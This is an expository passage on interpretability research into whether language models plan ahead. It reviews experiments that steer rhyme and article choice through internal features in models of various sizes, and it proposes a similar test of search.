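In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. This shows that the model can write towards a word it has been given, but not that it normally picks one in advance. The evidence that it does comes from features that were active without intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues found in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

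### Planning in smaller models and other tasks

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A model's internal representation of a word must cause it to write that word later (forward planning), and must also cause it to write earlier text that prepares for the word (backward planning). Finding information about a later word inside a network is not enough to show planning, because a model that always writes "0, 2, 4, 6" has predictable output but doesn't need to plan it.

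Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to anticipate the noun to produce "an" rather than "a". Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the largest produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always produced "a".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the models wrote the preceding article, "an". Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without this change. The features had little effect on sentences that required "a", probably because a model can get those right by always choosing the more common article.

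The results for couplets were weaker. The researchers suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhyme up to 60% of the time. The rest of the line also changed, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original wording did. So these models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward, from the rhyme to the words before it. Planning several tokens ahead was rare, though in a few couplets the largest model seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", before its last word.

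Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn one rhyme into another, they took the average activations for lines with the new rhyme and subtracted the average for lines with the old one. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme nearly as often as they normally rhymed. In one example, the intervention changed Gemma2 9B's output from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

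To test whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme, researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Even without the first line, it chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" as it answered questions made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

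Part of this effect may not require a plan. At the end of the first line, a network has to represent how that line ends. Changing this representation is a little like changing the line's last word, and the model could then retrieve the altered ending when it needs a rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, most of the steering effect passed through two components that retrieve information from the end of the first line. They mainly influenced word choice near the end of the second line, which suggests that the model prepares a few words ahead more than it plans the whole line.

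The line break in a poem is a better place to look for a plan, because it has no sound. Changing the activations there had a pronounced effect on the rhyme only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no such effect. When Jacopin injected a feature for a word at the line break, Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but this did not steer the rhyme at the end of the line.

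Jacopin also tried a method that doesn't depend on finding the right features. He used two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at one poem's line break with those from the other. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 attempts, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted. The text still contained the last word of the third line, so the model could have taken the rhyme directly from it.

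Overall, the results fit a gradual increase in planning with model size better than a sudden one, but the methods differ too much to identify a threshold. None of these experiments tested a leading model of late 2026.

### Foresight and search

All these experiments concern foresight about a single word or rhyme. The model represents where a phrase or line should end and adjusts some of the words before it. This shows that a network trained to predict the next token can prepare for later ones. Searching for a solution to a planning puzzle requires much more, because the solver has to compare whole sequences of actions.

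The "rabbit" and "habit" features come closest to search, since the network represented two possible endings at once. But there is no sign that it worked out a whole line for each and compared them. Lindsey and colleagues also found two-step inference from stored facts, with no alternatives to weigh, when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The network represented Texas and then Austin, and when they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became Sacramento.

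A comparable test of search could use the three-block problem, with the model answering without a written trace. Researchers would look for a representation of the position two actions ahead, in which B is on C and A is trapped underneath. If the model rejects "pick up B" because of that position, suppressing the representation should make it choose that action more often. Injecting a similar representation for the other option, unstacking C, should make the model avoid a move it would normally make.
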